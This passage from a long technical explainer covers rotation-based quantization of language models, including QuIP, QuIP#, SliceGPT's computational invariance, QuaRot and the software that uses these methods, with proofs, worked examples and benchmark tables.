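Here ε_j is the random sign for coordinate j, and R_ij is 1/√d or −1/√d. The terms have random signs, so they mostly cancel. y_i has mean zero and variance Σ_j x_j²/d = ‖x‖²/d, which, for a given d, depends only on the length of x. *DASHQuant* (2026) proves its error bound using only the fact that, after scaling, every coordinate is a random-sign sum whose coefficients form a vector of length 1.

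A sum of many small independent terms is close to a Gaussian, and even when it is not, its tails are at least as thin as a Gaussian bound requires:

P(|y_i| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−d t² / (2‖x‖²))

Multiplying the right side by d bounds the probability that any coordinate reaches t. From this, the average size of the largest coordinate is at most

‖x‖ √(2 ln(2d) / d)

so it grows only as √(log d / d) times the length. For d = 4,096, the largest coordinate averages at most 4.25 times the root mean square. In the original vector, it could be up to 64 times the root mean square.

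Jokar uses this ratio, the crest factor, to express the effect of outliers in bits of precision. Halving the ratio halves the rounding step, which gains one bit on a fine grid and about 0.8 bits on a 4-bit grid. In a real 3,072 by 2,048 activation matrix, rotation reduced the ratio from 28 to 5, a gain of about 2.5 bits. Rotation gains less when small groups of values already have their own scales, because the largest of G values can be at most √G times their root mean square. For a group that starts at this limit, the bound implies a gain of about 1.8 bits with 128 values and 1.0 with 32.

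A uniformly random rotation makes a vector's coordinates closer to Gaussian than a randomized Hadamard transform does, but it takes about d² operations for a vector with d coordinates. *Quantizing With Randomized Hadamard Transforms* (Ben-Basat, Kuszmaul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the faster Hadamard method produces values far from Gaussian. If two coordinates are equal and the rest are zero, every rotated coordinate is either 0 or ±√(2/d) times the vector's length. This does no harm with an ordinary integer grid, because the largest value is only 1.4 times the root mean square, but it matters when the quantizer assumes a Gaussian. DRIVE, a scheme that keeps only the sign of each rotated coordinate and one overall scale, has a relative squared error of about 0.36 with uniformly random rotations, but the proven upper bound with one Hadamard transform is 0.5.

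Applying two randomized Hadamard transforms in a row fixes this. Ben-Basat and colleagues prove that the cumulative distribution of any coordinate then differs from a Gaussian's by at most 1.28/√d, or 0.02 for d = 4,096. Quantizers that round several coordinates jointly also need the coordinates to be nearly uncorrelated, which takes three transforms. Few real vectors are as bad as the worst case, and a check that takes time proportional to d can determine how many transforms a given vector needs.

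### How QuIP measures rounding error

*QuIP* (Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced rotation as a tool for quantizing language models. The method rounds only the weights and leaves the activations in 16-bit floating point. *QuIP* represents a layer as Wx, where W has m rows, one per output, and n columns, one per input channel. This is the transpose of the convention used so far.

Writing Ŵ for the rounded weights, QuIP tries to minimize the average squared change in the layer's output:

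E‖(Ŵ − W)x‖² = tr((Ŵ − W) H (Ŵ − W)ᵀ), where H = E[xxᵀ]

The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. This quantity is a proxy loss because it measures error one layer at a time, without accounting for how later layers change that error. QuIP estimates H from 128 text segments of 2,048 tokens each. The diagonal entry H_jj is the mean square of input channel j, so errors in the weights that multiply an outlier channel add a lot to the loss. The off-diagonal entries measure which channels rise and fall together. Rounding errors in the weights for those channels can offset each other.

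For example, suppose a layer has two inputs with mean square 1 and correlation 0.9, so that H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. Both weights are 0.4 and must be rounded to integers. Rounding to the nearest integer gives (0, 0). The errors are (−0.4, −0.4), and the loss is 0.16 + 0.16 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.608. Rounding the second weight up instead gives (0, 1), with errors (−0.4, 0.6). The second error is now larger, but the loss falls to 0.088 because the two errors largely cancel in the output.

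### Rounding with feedback

QuIP's rounding procedure, LDLQ, finds such compensating errors systematically. It rounds the columns of W one after another. Before it rounds column k, it adds a correction that depends linearly on the errors made so far:

Ŵ_k = Q(W_k + (W_{1:k−1} − Ŵ_{1:k−1}) a_k)

where Q rounds to the nearest integer and a_k is a list of k − 1 coefficients. The coefficients come from factoring H as

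H = (M + I) D (M + I)ᵀ

where M has nonzero entries only above the diagonal, D is diagonal with no negative entries, and I is the identity matrix. The vector a_k consists of the entries above the diagonal in column k of M. In the example, the only coefficient is 0.9. LDLQ rounds the first weight to 0, adds 0.9 × 0.4 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.76 to 1.

With these coefficients, the loss becomes a weighted sum of squares, Σ_k D_k ‖η_k‖², where η_k is the error from rounding the corrected column. Rounding errors on an integer grid have an average square of 1/12, so the average loss is (m/12) tr(D). Plain nearest rounding has an average loss of (m/12) tr(H). In the example, D has entries 0.19 and 1, so tr(D) is 1.19, while tr(H) is 2.

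Chee and colleagues prove that no other choice of coefficients based on H alone does better, on average or in the worst case. They also prove that LDLQ gives the same results as OPTQ (also known as GPTQ), an established method for rounding the weights of large models. In OPT models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, tr(D) was at most 0.65 times tr(H), so feedback removes at least about a third of the expected loss even without rotation.

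### Incoherence

LDLQ does no better than plain rounding when H is diagonal. The inputs are then uncorrelated, so no weight can compensate for another's error, and D equals H. Chee and colleagues' Theorem 4 shows that any set of eigenvalues allows this case, so the eigenvalues of H alone cannot guarantee an advantage. The directions of the eigenvectors also matter, and they should not line up with the coordinate axes.

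QuIP's name for this property is incoherence. Write H = QΛQᵀ, where the columns of Q are the eigenvectors and Λ holds the eigenvalues. H is μ-incoherent if every entry of Q satisfies

|Q_ij| ≤ μ/√n

The smallest possible μ is 1, when all entries have equal size. An outlier channel that is uncorrelated with the others would produce an eigenvector along a single coordinate, which requires μ = √n. Similarly, a weight matrix W is μ-incoherent if no entry exceeds μ times the root mean square of all entries.

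Incoherence gives the bound that the eigenvalues alone could not:

tr(D) ≤ (μ²/n) (tr H^{1/2})²

Here tr H^{1/2} is the sum of the square roots of H's eigenvalues. If only k eigenvalues are nonzero, the right side is at most (μ²k/n) tr(H), so LDLQ does clearly better when k is much smaller than n/μ². In most layers of the OPT models that Chee and colleagues examined, fewer than a quarter of the eigenvalues exceeded 1% of the largest.

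Suppose there are two inputs and H is diagonal with entries 1.9 and 0.1, so one channel is much larger than the other. LDLQ cannot help, and tr(D) = 2. The 2 by 2 Hadamard matrix turns this H into [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], the matrix of the earlier example, for which tr(D) = 1.19. The rotation has turned the difference in size between the channels into a correlation, which feedback can exploit. *CurveTQ* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this gain is limited. The product of the entries of D equals the determinant of H, which is 0.19 in both cases because no rotation can change it. With the product fixed, the sum of the entries, tr(D), is smallest when they are equal, so a rotation helps by making them more alike.

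Incoherent weights help for a simpler reason: without outliers, their grid can have a smaller step.

QuIP makes both matrices incoherent by replacing W with UWVᵀ and H with VHVᵀ, where U and V are random rotations. The rotations cancel inside the trace, so they don't change the proxy loss. To save time, QuIP builds each rotation from two smaller random ones. For n = 4,096 these are 64 by 64, and applying them takes about 524,000 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. They can be regenerated from a random seed, so they take up almost no storage.

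The theory assumes that weights can round to any integer, but a real grid has a smallest and a largest value. Chee and colleagues construct a case in which clipping to a 4-bit grid makes LDLQ worse than nearest rounding. They also designed a variant with a guarantee for finite grids, whose bound on the loss shrinks by a factor of four with each extra bit. Their experiments use plain LDLQ because clipping rarely caused trouble in practice.

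### QuIP at 2 bits

For Llama 2 70B, QuIP and OPTQ performed almost equally well with 4-bit weights. At 3 bits, perplexity on WikiText was 3.85 with QuIP and 4.91 with OPTQ, compared with 3.32 at 16 bits. At 2 bits, it was 6.33 with QuIP and 123.9 with OPTQ. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, the 2-bit QuIP model scored 75.1% and the 2-bit OPTQ model 50.5%, about the same as guessing. The 16-bit model scored 80.9%.

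Chee and colleagues then combined incoherence processing with four rounding methods. The table shows the results for OPT-30B with 2-bit weights. At 16 bits, the model has a perplexity of 9.56 and answers 72.4% of LAMBADA correctly.

| Rounding method | Perplexity without incoherence processing | Perplexity with it | LAMBADA without it | LAMBADA with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 41,548 | 12.04 | 0.0% | 60.6% |
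| Greedy updates | 4,817 | 11.59 | 0.0% | 64.5% |
| LDLQ | 71.70 | 11.48 | 25.8% | 65.2% |
| LDLQ with reordering and greedy updates | 49.40 | 11.68 | 26.4% | 62.3% |

Once the matrices are incoherent, the choice of rounding method makes little difference to perplexity, which is surprising because the theory is mostly about LDLQ. Nearest rounding uses no feedback, and its expected loss for a given step size depends on tr(H), which rotation leaves unchanged. Rotation must therefore improve nearest rounding so much mainly by giving the weights a better range.

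Rotation is only partly responsible for that, because QuIP's incoherence processing also rescales the channels and sets the grid's range from the typical weight instead of the largest one. Chee and colleagues separated these steps on OPT-350M, a small model, averaging perplexity over three text collections. At 3 bits, rotation alone did worse than rescaling alone, with a perplexity of 42.3 against 32.6. Combining the two gave 31.3, and adding the new range lowered it to 26.4. Shuffling the channels at random before applying the two small rotations had an even larger effect at 2 bits, lowering the average perplexity of OPT-125M by 74.

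### What QuIP# changed

Tseng, Chee and colleagues (2024), in *QuIP#*, replaced QuIP's pairs of small rotations with randomized Hadamard transforms. These need only about n log n additions and give better guarantees. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rotated H is incoherent with

μ = √(2 ln(2n²/δ))

For n = 4,096 and δ = 0.01, μ is about 6.6, compared with a worst case of 64. The guarantee is still loose, and the practical gains exceed it. For an H with k equal nonzero eigenvalues, the bound on tr(D) beats plain rounding only if k is below about 93.

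Storing the random signs takes less than 0.01 bits per weight. A separate 16-bit scale for every 64 weights takes 0.25 bits per weight, which is a lot when each weight has only 2 bits. Tseng and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had proved that Hadamard matrices exist for every multiple of 4. For sizes without a suitable matrix, they offered a randomized Fourier transform, which needs only an even size. It was nearly as good, giving Llama 2 7B a perplexity of 8.30 at 2 bits, compared with 8.22 for the Hadamard transform.

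The other main change in QuIP# uses the Gaussian distribution that rotation gives the weights. Rounding eight weights separately, with four values each, creates a grid of points that fills an eight-dimensional cube. Groups of eight Gaussian weights form a roughly ball-shaped cloud, so the grid points near the cube's corners are rarely used. QuIP# instead rounds eight weights together to one of 2¹⁶ points, which still takes 2 bits per weight. The points are roughly those inside a ball in the E8 lattice, the arrangement that packs equal balls most densely in eight dimensions.

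The lattice's symmetry shrinks the lookup table from 65,536 entries, which would be too large for a graphics processor's fastest memory, to 256. In each 16-bit code, eight bits select a pattern of absolute values, seven give the signs of seven coordinates, and a parity rule fixes the eighth sign. The last bit shifts every coordinate up or down by a quarter. LDLQ works as before, except that it corrects and rounds eight columns at a time.

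QuIP# also fine-tunes the remaining unrounded parameters to imitate the original model. Tseng and colleagues measured how much each change affected WikiText perplexity at 2 bits. They tested with a longer context than Chee and colleagues did, so their 16-bit baseline perplexity is slightly lower.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 5.12 | 4.57 | 3.12 |
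| QuIP | not reported | 13.5 | 5.90 |
| QuIP# without lattice or fine-tuning | 11.2 | 7.04 | 4.58 |
| QuIP# without fine-tuning | 8.22 | 6.06 | 4.16 |
| QuIP# | 6.19 | 5.35 | 3.91 |

Tseng and colleagues credit the Hadamard transform for the drop from 13.5 to 7.04 on the 13B model, but the QuIP figures come from another group's paper, so differences in setup may account for some of it. QuIP# also did better than OmniQuant, which uses learned scaling. At 2 bits and the shorter context, OmniQuant gave Llama 2 7B a perplexity of 37.4, while QuIP# gave 12.3 without the lattice or fine-tuning and 6.66 with both.

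Smaller weights also speed up text generation, which spends most of its time reading weights from memory. On an NVIDIA RTX 4090, Llama 2 7B produced 106 tokens per second with 2-bit QuIP# and 33 in FP16. With AQLM, a method whose learned tables are too large for the fastest memory, the model produced 21. The 70B model does not fit on that card in FP16, but it ran at 26 tokens per second with QuIP#.

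### 2-bit weights in 2025 and 2026

Later methods kept the rotation and improved the code. *QTIP* (2024) uses a trellis code because rotated weights look like independent Gaussian samples, for which communications engineers have long had good codes. Each weight adds two new bits to a running string, and the decoder computes the weight's value from the latest 16 bits, so neighbouring weights share most of their bits. A search over whole sequences finds the string that fits the weights best. *Proteus* (2026) uses the same approach with a code that the decoder computes without a lookup table.

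In October 2026, Ding and colleagues compared QTIP, Proteus and their own CurveTQ without fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy over a set of tasks that differs between models, so the methods can be compared only on the same model.

| Model | 16-bit | QTIP, 2.00 bits | Proteus, 2.00 bits | CurveTQ, 2.29 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66.6% | 61.7% | 61.8% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.2% | 49.8% | 51.5% | 54.0% |
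| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 62.0% | 46.8% | 48.0% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 70.2% | 65.4% | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.3% | 65.6% | 66.0% | 68.2% |

With 2-bit weights, small recent models still lose between 9 and 15 points here, while the larger models lose between 3 and 6. With 4-bit weights, all three methods come within about a point of each other. Part of CurveTQ's lead comes from its extra 0.29 bits. When Ding and colleagues gave QTIP and Proteus the most useful piece of that extra information, both gained between 1 and 3 points on the three smaller Instruct models in their tests.

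CurveTQ does not rotate the weights, which makes it a good test of what rotation contributes. Its search weights errors by the entries of D, so an error counts for more where D is large. In one Llama-2-7B matrix, the largest entry of D was about 2,500 times the smallest before rotation and 2.7 times the smallest afterwards. Weighting errors by D should therefore make little difference after rotation.

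On Llama-2-7B, rotation improved the accuracy of an unweighted search by 4.7 points, and weighting improved that of an unrotated search by 4.3. Adding weighting to the rotated search gained only another 0.1 points. On Qwen3-VL-4B, rotation beat weighting by 1.1 points. For weights, rotation is therefore one way to handle differences between channels, but a careful enough rounding procedure can handle them without it. Such a procedure is practical because weights are rounded only once, in advance, whereas activations must be rounded every time the model runs.

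Models can also reach 2 bits through training. In *LC-QAT*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) start from a good post-training quantization and train the model with its weights already in a 2-bit vector code. They report better results than earlier methods of this kind, with 0.1% to 10% of the training data. At 4 bits, where plain rounding loses less, many developers don't use rotation. Jokar found that the leading mixture-of-experts models released with 4-bit weights in 2025 and 2026 use no such transform, although some other official releases do.

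Rotation also has a cost at run time. QuIP and QuIP# store rotated weights, so each layer must rotate its input, multiply it by the stored matrix and rotate the result back:

Wx ≈ Uᵀ(Ŵ(Vx))

where Ŵ now stands for the rounded version of UWVᵀ. In Chee and colleagues' implementation, OPT-66B took 81 milliseconds per token with QuIP and 53 with OPTQ. Fast Hadamard code has narrowed the gap. When Ding and colleagues added QTIP's rotation to their own decoder, it lost between 4% and 11% of its speed. All these methods leave the activations at 16 bits. *QuaRot* fuses most of the rotations into neighbouring weights, which removes most of the extra work and leaves the activations rotated when the time comes to round them.

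## How can a whole transformer be rotated without changing its output?

Much of the computation in QuIP#'s run-time rotations is wasted, because each layer rotates its output back and the next layer rotates the same vector again. If the residual stream stayed rotated throughout, the rotations between blocks would cancel and need no computation. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer can be rotated this way without changing its output, and named the property computational invariance.

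### The proof

Let X be the residual stream, with one row per token, and let Q be any d by d orthogonal matrix. The goal is to build a second network whose stream is XQ at every depth but that gives the same output as the original.

The first step is to get rid of the gains in RMSNorm. Write N(X) for the operation that divides each row by its root mean square. RMSNorm followed by a block's input matrix W_in then computes

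RMSNorm(X) W_in = N(X) diag(g) W_in

so multiplying diag(g) into W_in in advance leaves a normalization without gains. This step is necessary because gains and rotations do not commute. Take gains of 2 and 1, the vector (1, 0), and the 2 by 2 Hadamard matrix. Applying the gains first and then rotating gives (1.41, 1.41), while the reverse order gives (1.41, 0.71). (Both results leave out the division, which is the same in either order.)

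Without gains, normalization and rotation do commute. A row x becomes xQ, and its squared length is xQQᵀxᵀ = xxᵀ, the same as before. N therefore divides by the same number, which gives

N(XQ) = N(X)Q, or equivalently N(XQᵀ)Q = N(X)

The last step is to change every matrix that writes to the stream or reads from it:

| Matrix | Role | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| W_embd | Token embeddings, which start the stream | W_embd Q |
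| W_in | Query, key, value, gate and up projections, which read from it | Qᵀ W_in |
| W_out | Attention output and down projections, which write to it | W_out Q |
| W_head | Final layer, which scores possible next tokens | Qᵀ W_head |

If W_out has a bias, it rotates too. Biases inside a block stay as they are.

In the new network, the stream starts out as XQ because the embeddings are rotated. Suppose it is still XQ when it reaches some block. Normalization turns it into N(X)Q, and the input matrices produce N(X)QQᵀW_in = N(X)W_in, as in the original network. The block's internal computations, including the softmax in attention and the nonlinear function in the FFN, therefore give the same results as before. The output matrix then writes ZQ instead of Z. The residual connection adds this to the stream, and XQ + ZQ = (X + Z)Q, so the next block also receives the original stream times Q. At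 the end, N(X)QQᵀW_head = N(X)W_head, so the model's predictions are unchanged apart from floating-point error.

*SliceGPT* gives the proof for a network whose residual connection carries the normalized vector. The same steps work for Llama models, which add each block's output to the unnormalized vector.

The proof also shows that rotating the residual stream leaves the activations inside each block unchanged, including their outliers. The rotation therefore doesn't reduce the massive activations at the input to the down projection, which are the largest in LLaMA2-7B.

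### Models with LayerNorm

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates before dividing, and a rotation generally changes that mean. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore convert LayerNorm models, such as OPT, to RMSNorm before rotating them. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the matrix M = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones, so they multiply the embeddings and every output matrix by M in advance.

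Every vector added to the stream then has mean zero, so their sum does too. LayerNorm's mean subtraction therefore does nothing, and the standard deviation it divides by equals the root mean square. The change doesn't affect the output because the original network already subtracted the mean each time it read the stream. LayerNorm's gains go into the next matrix, as before, and its learned offsets can go into that matrix's bias.

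### One rotation for the whole stream

The sum XQ + ZQ simplifies only if both terms contain the same Q, so all blocks have to share one rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues needed a different rotation for each block because they wanted to make models smaller. They ran calibration text through the model and rotated each block's input onto its principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The last coordinates then carry little information, so one can delete them along with the matching rows and columns of the weights.

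To switch from one block's rotation to the next, the residual connection must multiply the stream by Q_{ℓ−1}ᵀQ_ℓ. The connection has no weight matrix to absorb this product, so the model must compute it at run time. With 25% of the coordinates removed, WikiText perplexity rose from 9.33 to 9.68 for OPT-66B and from 3.32 to 4.60 for Llama 2 70B.

The theorem holds for any orthogonal Q, so Q can be a Hadamard matrix instead of a matrix of principal components. Principal components concentrate as much of the stream as possible in a few coordinates, but rounding works better when the stream is spread across many.

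### QuaRot's five rotations

*QuaRot* rotates the residual stream with a single randomized Hadamard matrix and adds further rotations inside the blocks. The labels R1 to R4 in the table come from *SpinQuant*, a later method that learns some of its rotations. The compute figures are for one token in one layer of LLaMA2-7B, calculated from the fast Hadamard algorithm.

| What the method rotates | Label | Fused or online | Additions and subtractions |
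|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | R1 | Fused | 0 |
| Values, within each attention head | R2 | Fused | 0 |
| Attention output, across heads | none | Online, with the inverse fused | about 20,000 |
| Queries and keys, within each head | R3 | Online for both | about 57,000 |
| Input to the down projection | R4 | Online, with the inverse fused | about 1.9 million |

For comparison, the layer's seven weight matrices take about 202 million multiplications per token. *QuaRot* counts one and a half online Hadamard transforms per layer, apparently leaving out those for the queries and keys. QuIP's approach takes two for each weight matrix.

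Rotating the input to the down projection is the most expensive of the five. The FFN computes

h = σ(N(X)W_gate) ∘ (N(X)W_up)

where σ is a nonlinear function and ∘ multiplies matching coordinates. The down projection then computes hW_down, which equals (hH)(HᵀW_down) for any Hadamard rotation H. The factor Hᵀ can go into W_down. The factor H cannot go into W_gate or W_up, because σ and ∘ act on each coordinate separately. If σ sets negative numbers to zero, for example, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and the 2 by 2 Hadamard matrix then gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (0, 1.41), which σ leaves alone. The model must therefore compute hH for every token.

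The count in the table is high because LLaMA2-7B has 11,008 = 64 × 172 channels in this layer, and most of the additions come from multiplying by a 172 by 172 Hadamard matrix. The 70B model needs only about 1.1 million additions, although its layer is much wider, because the corresponding matrix is only 28 by 28. Some models have widths that don't fit QuaRot's construction. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) lists several such widths from the configurations of 42 models, including 10,944 and 1,408 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. These layers fall back to separate rotations of smaller blocks unless the software builds a larger Hadamard matrix. Suitable matrices exist, and the one for 10,944 can be built by combining matrices of sizes 684 and 16.

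Attention is easier, because part of it is linear. Each head takes a weighted average of the value vectors of different tokens, P_hV_h, where the matrix P_h holds the attention weights. P_h mixes tokens while a rotation mixes channels, so the order does not matter:

P_h(V_hH) = (P_hV_h)H

H can be fused into a head's value projection and Hᵀ into the matching rows of the output projection, so the values enter the cache already rotated.

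This works only within a head, because each head has its own attention weights and mixing values from different heads before the averaging would change the result. To spread outliers across heads too, QuaRot applies a second rotation online, after the averaging, and fuses its inverse into the output projection. Together, the two rotations form one large Hadamard matrix over all the channels. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 heads of 128 channels, that matrix takes 12 rounds of additions, but only 5 run online because the other 7 belong to the first rotation, which is fused into the weights.

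Queries and keys meet in a dot product, which does not change if both vectors rotate in the same way. One might expect to fuse this rotation too. But Llama models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which turns pairs of coordinates by angles that depend on the token's position. Let T_m be this operation at position m. Fusing H into the query and key projections would put it before RoPE, and the score for a query q at position m and a key k at position n would become

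(qHT_m)(kHT_n)ᵀ = qH T_mT_nᵀ Hᵀkᵀ

Rotating queries and keys before RoPE puts the position-dependent matrix T_mT_nᵀ between H and Hᵀ, so they cannot cancel. Rotating after RoPE gives qT_m HHᵀ T_nᵀkᵀ, where they cancel. QuaRot therefore rotates queries and keys online, after RoPE.

QuaRot rotates the keys so that it can store them in 4 bits. Storing them before RoPE would avoid rotating the query, but the model would then have to undo the rotation and apply RoPE to every cached key each time it generates a token. QuaRot instead rotates and stores the keys after RoPE, so each step rotates only the new token's query and key.

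### Rounding the rotated model

After the rotations, QuaRot rounds the weights with GPTQ, using one scale per output channel and 128 calibration samples. It rounds activations at run time, using one scale per token and clipping at a fixed 90% of the largest value. Cached keys and values have one scale and one offset per group of 128. Rotating LLaMA2-70B took 5 minutes on an NVIDIA A100, and rounding its weights took another 2 hours.

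W4A4KV4 uses 4-bit arithmetic for only part of the computation. The linear layers multiply 4-bit integers, but attention converts the cached vectors back to FP16 before computing with them. The queries and the residual stream stay in FP16. The normalization and the online Hadamard transforms use 32-bit floating point.

### Accuracy on LLaMA-2

The table compares WikiText perplexity at 4 bits. The SmoothQuant and OmniQuant figures come from Shao and colleagues.

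| Method | Weight rounding | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quantization | none | 5.47 | 4.88 | 3.32 |
| SmoothQuant | Nearest | 83.12 | 35.88 | not reported |
| OmniQuant | Nearest | 14.26 | 12.30 | not reported |
| QuaRot | Nearest | 8.37 | 6.09 | 4.14 |
| QUIK, with 256 outlier channels in higher precision | GPTQ | 8.87 | 7.78 | 6.91 |
| QuaRot | GPTQ | 6.10 | 5.40 | 3.79 |

*QuaRot* compares its GPTQ result of 6.10 with SmoothQuant's 83.12, but the two runs also round the weights differently. When both use nearest rounding, the results are 8.37 and 83.12, so rotation still accounts for nearly all of the improvement. GPTQ also has an advantage in this table because its calibration samples come from WikiText's training set.

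Accuracy on six tests is less susceptible to that problem. The tests are PIQA, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, LAMBADA and the two parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. In every quantized column, weights, activations and cache all have the stated number of bits.

| Model | FP16 | 8 bits, nearest | 6 bits, nearest | 4 bits, nearest | 4 bits, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 69.82% | 69.65% | 69.42% | 58.26% | 65.64% |
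| LLaMA2-13B | 72.59% | 72.46% | 72.56% | 67.16% | 69.79% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 77.07% | 77.17% | 77.21% | 73.63% | 75.98% |

At 4 bits, the 70B model loses about 1 point and the 7B model about 4. The 7B model drops by 2.3 points on PIQA but by more than 5 on WinoGrande and on the harder part of ARC. GPTQ also helps the 7B model much more than the 70B model, recovering over 7 points.

At 8 bits, QuaRot with nearest rounding is practically lossless, with a perplexity of 5.50 for the 7B model and 3.33 for the 70B model. SmoothQuant was almost as good on LLaMA2-7B, but it needed calibration text and a tuned migration strength. QuaRot needs neither at 8 bits because a Hadamard matrix spreads an outlier no matter which channel it is in.

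Even after rotation, activations seem to be the hardest part to round. Rounding only the cache of LLaMA2-7B to 4 bits raises perplexity by 0.04, and rounding only the weights raises it by 0.13 (using a slightly better grid, with an offset as well as a scale). Rounding the weights, cache and activations together raises it by 0.63, which leaves about 0.46 for the activations if the effects roughly add up. Within the cache, keys are more sensitive than values. Perplexity is 5.75 with 4-bit keys and 2-bit values, but 8.06 with 2-bit keys and 4-bit values.

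LLaMA-2 is also fairly easy to quantize. QuaRot raised the perplexity of LLaMA3-8B from 6.14 to 8.16, and did even worse on LLaMA3-70B. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 73.11% to 66.34% on the same six tests.

### Hadamard or random?

By the invariance theorem, any orthogonal matrix can rotate the residual stream without changing the model's output. *QuaRot* tested a random orthogonal matrix in place of the fused Hadamard matrix, keeping fast Hadamard transforms for the online rotations.

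| Residual rotation at W4A4KV4 | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random orthogonal | 7.45 | 5.84 | 4.07 |
| Randomized Hadamard | 6.10 | 5.40 | 3.79 |

The Hadamard matrix gives a lower perplexity than a random matrix at every size, probably because it spreads a single spike perfectly evenly, while the entries of a random matrix vary in magnitude. For the key-value cache, AMD also found Hadamard rotations more accurate than random ones and better suited to fast code.

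### Speed and memory

The speed tests used an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and timed only a single transformer block because whole models did not fit at large batch sizes. For prompts of 2,048 tokens, a 4-bit LLaMA2-7B block was 1.97 to 2.16 times as fast as in FP16, and a LLaMA2-70B block was 3.16 to 3.33 times as fast. During text generation, the 4-bit version reduced a block's memory use by a factor of 3.6 to 3.75 in the 7B model and about 3.9 in the 70B model.

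The Hadamard transform before the down projection added about 7% to that layer's running time in the 7B and 13B models and about 1% or less in the 70B model. This fits the operation counts above, where the transform's operations equal about 4% of the layer's multiplications in the 7B model and 0.5% in the 70B model. On matrices the size of the attention output projection, the transform added 7% to 19%.

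A 4-bit cache saves time only when the time saved reading it from memory exceeds the extra time spent quantizing it. With about 2,000 tokens in the cache and the 7B model's head sizes, one attention step with the 4-bit cache took 1.16 milliseconds for a single sequence, compared with 0.71 in FP16. For 32 sequences at once, it took 1.25 milliseconds, compared with 2.10 in FP16.

### Rotations in released software

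Several released models and the main open-source inference programs have since adopted rotations, mostly with less aggressive quantization than W4A4KV4. The first large deployment was probably Phi Silica, a language model built into Windows 11 on Copilot+ PCs. According to Microsoft's *Phi Silica, small but mighty on-device SLM* (2024), the developers converted its LayerNorm to RMSNorm and fused Hadamard rotations into the weights, following QuaRot. The embedding layer rotates the vectors once, and the final layer rotates them back.

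Most of its weights use 4 bits, but 4 to 8 of its 128 weight matrices use 8 bits, and its activations use 16 bits. Outliers do little damage in 16-bit activations, so the rotation mainly helps the weights. In tests with 4-bit weights and unrounded activations, accuracy fell from 80.47% to 79.76% on PIQA and from 63.48% to 60.49% on the harder part of ARC. Microsoft's *Running Distilled DeepSeek R1 models locally on Copilot+ PCs* (2025) describes the same method, with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

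Meta used SpinQuant to make quantized versions of its Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters that run on phones. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 4-bit weights, with one scale for every 32 weights, and 8-bit activations. Software Mansion's *LLAMA3_2_3B_QLORA*, a documentation page for a mobile app library, lists the SpinQuant version as the new standard quantized 3B model.

For servers, Red Hat's *LLM Compressor 0.7.0 release recap* (2025) announced QuIP-style and SpinQuant-style rotations in LLM Compressor, which prepares models for the inference program vLLM. At first, the only SpinQuant rotations the tool offered were the two fused ones, R1 and R2, and the examples left activations at 16 bits. Red Hat's *Supported model compression workflows* now lists both styles of rotation for its commercial product. vLLM's *Attention Quantization in LLM Compressor* still describes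 support for the online rotation of queries and keys as incomplete.

The speed of online rotations depends heavily on how they are implemented. vLLM's *Applying Transforms to Improve Quantization Accuracy* reports a test in which a model with 4-bit weights took 0.440 seconds without online rotations, 0.449 with a specialized Hadamard routine, and 1.292 with ordinary matrix multiplication. By default, the tool rotates only each layer's input, because vLLM found that rotating the output as well was slow and did not improve accuracy.

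Rotations are also commonly applied to the key-value cache. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, added Hadamard rotations of the cache in *llama : rotate activations for better quantization* (2026), with a setting to turn them off. ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's inference engine, has a similar option for 4-bit caches. DeepSeek-V3.2's inference code applies a Hadamard rotation to queries and keys in the indexer, the part of the model that selects which earlier tokens to attend to. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v32.layers* describes this rotation, and NVIDIA links to DeepSeek's code as the reference for its own version.

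AMD has gone furthest towards 4-bit activations. Its software for MI355X processors rounds weights and activations to MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format in which small blocks of values share a scale. Plain rounding raised the perplexity of Qwen3-8B from 9.72 to 10.72, and learned rotations reduced it to 10.16. AMD could have fused the rotation of the residual stream but computes it online because this was more accurate in its tests. An online rotation can also differ between layers, whereas a fused one would need extra matrices on the residual connection to do this.

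Computing the rotation as a separate step made generation 4% to 8% slower on the three standard Qwen3 models that AMD tested. Merging it with the rounding step and rotating blocks of 64 channels instead of 128 reduced the slowdown to between 0.3% and 0.8%. AMD justifies the smaller blocks by noting that the rotation is still exact, but an exact rotation guarantees the same output only before rounding.

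The value of rotation also depends on the number format. Jokar finds that rotating within each block still helps with MXFP4. NVIDIA's NVFP4 has more precise shared scales, and rotation makes little difference to accuracy at inference.

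## Are some rotations better than others?

Every rotation of the residual stream leaves the full-precision model unchanged. But rounding depends on where each vector lies relative to the axes, so two rotations can produce quantized models of very different quality.

The bounds on rotated coordinates apply to one vector at a time, but a single rotation of the residual stream has to suit every token in every layer. Take the vectors (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), both of length 1. The 2 by 2 Hadamard matrix turns each into the other, so the largest coordinate across the two vectors is still 1. Rotating both by 22.5 degrees instead gives each a largest coordinate of 0.92. Someone who knows the vectors can therefore find a better rotation than a Hadamard matrix.

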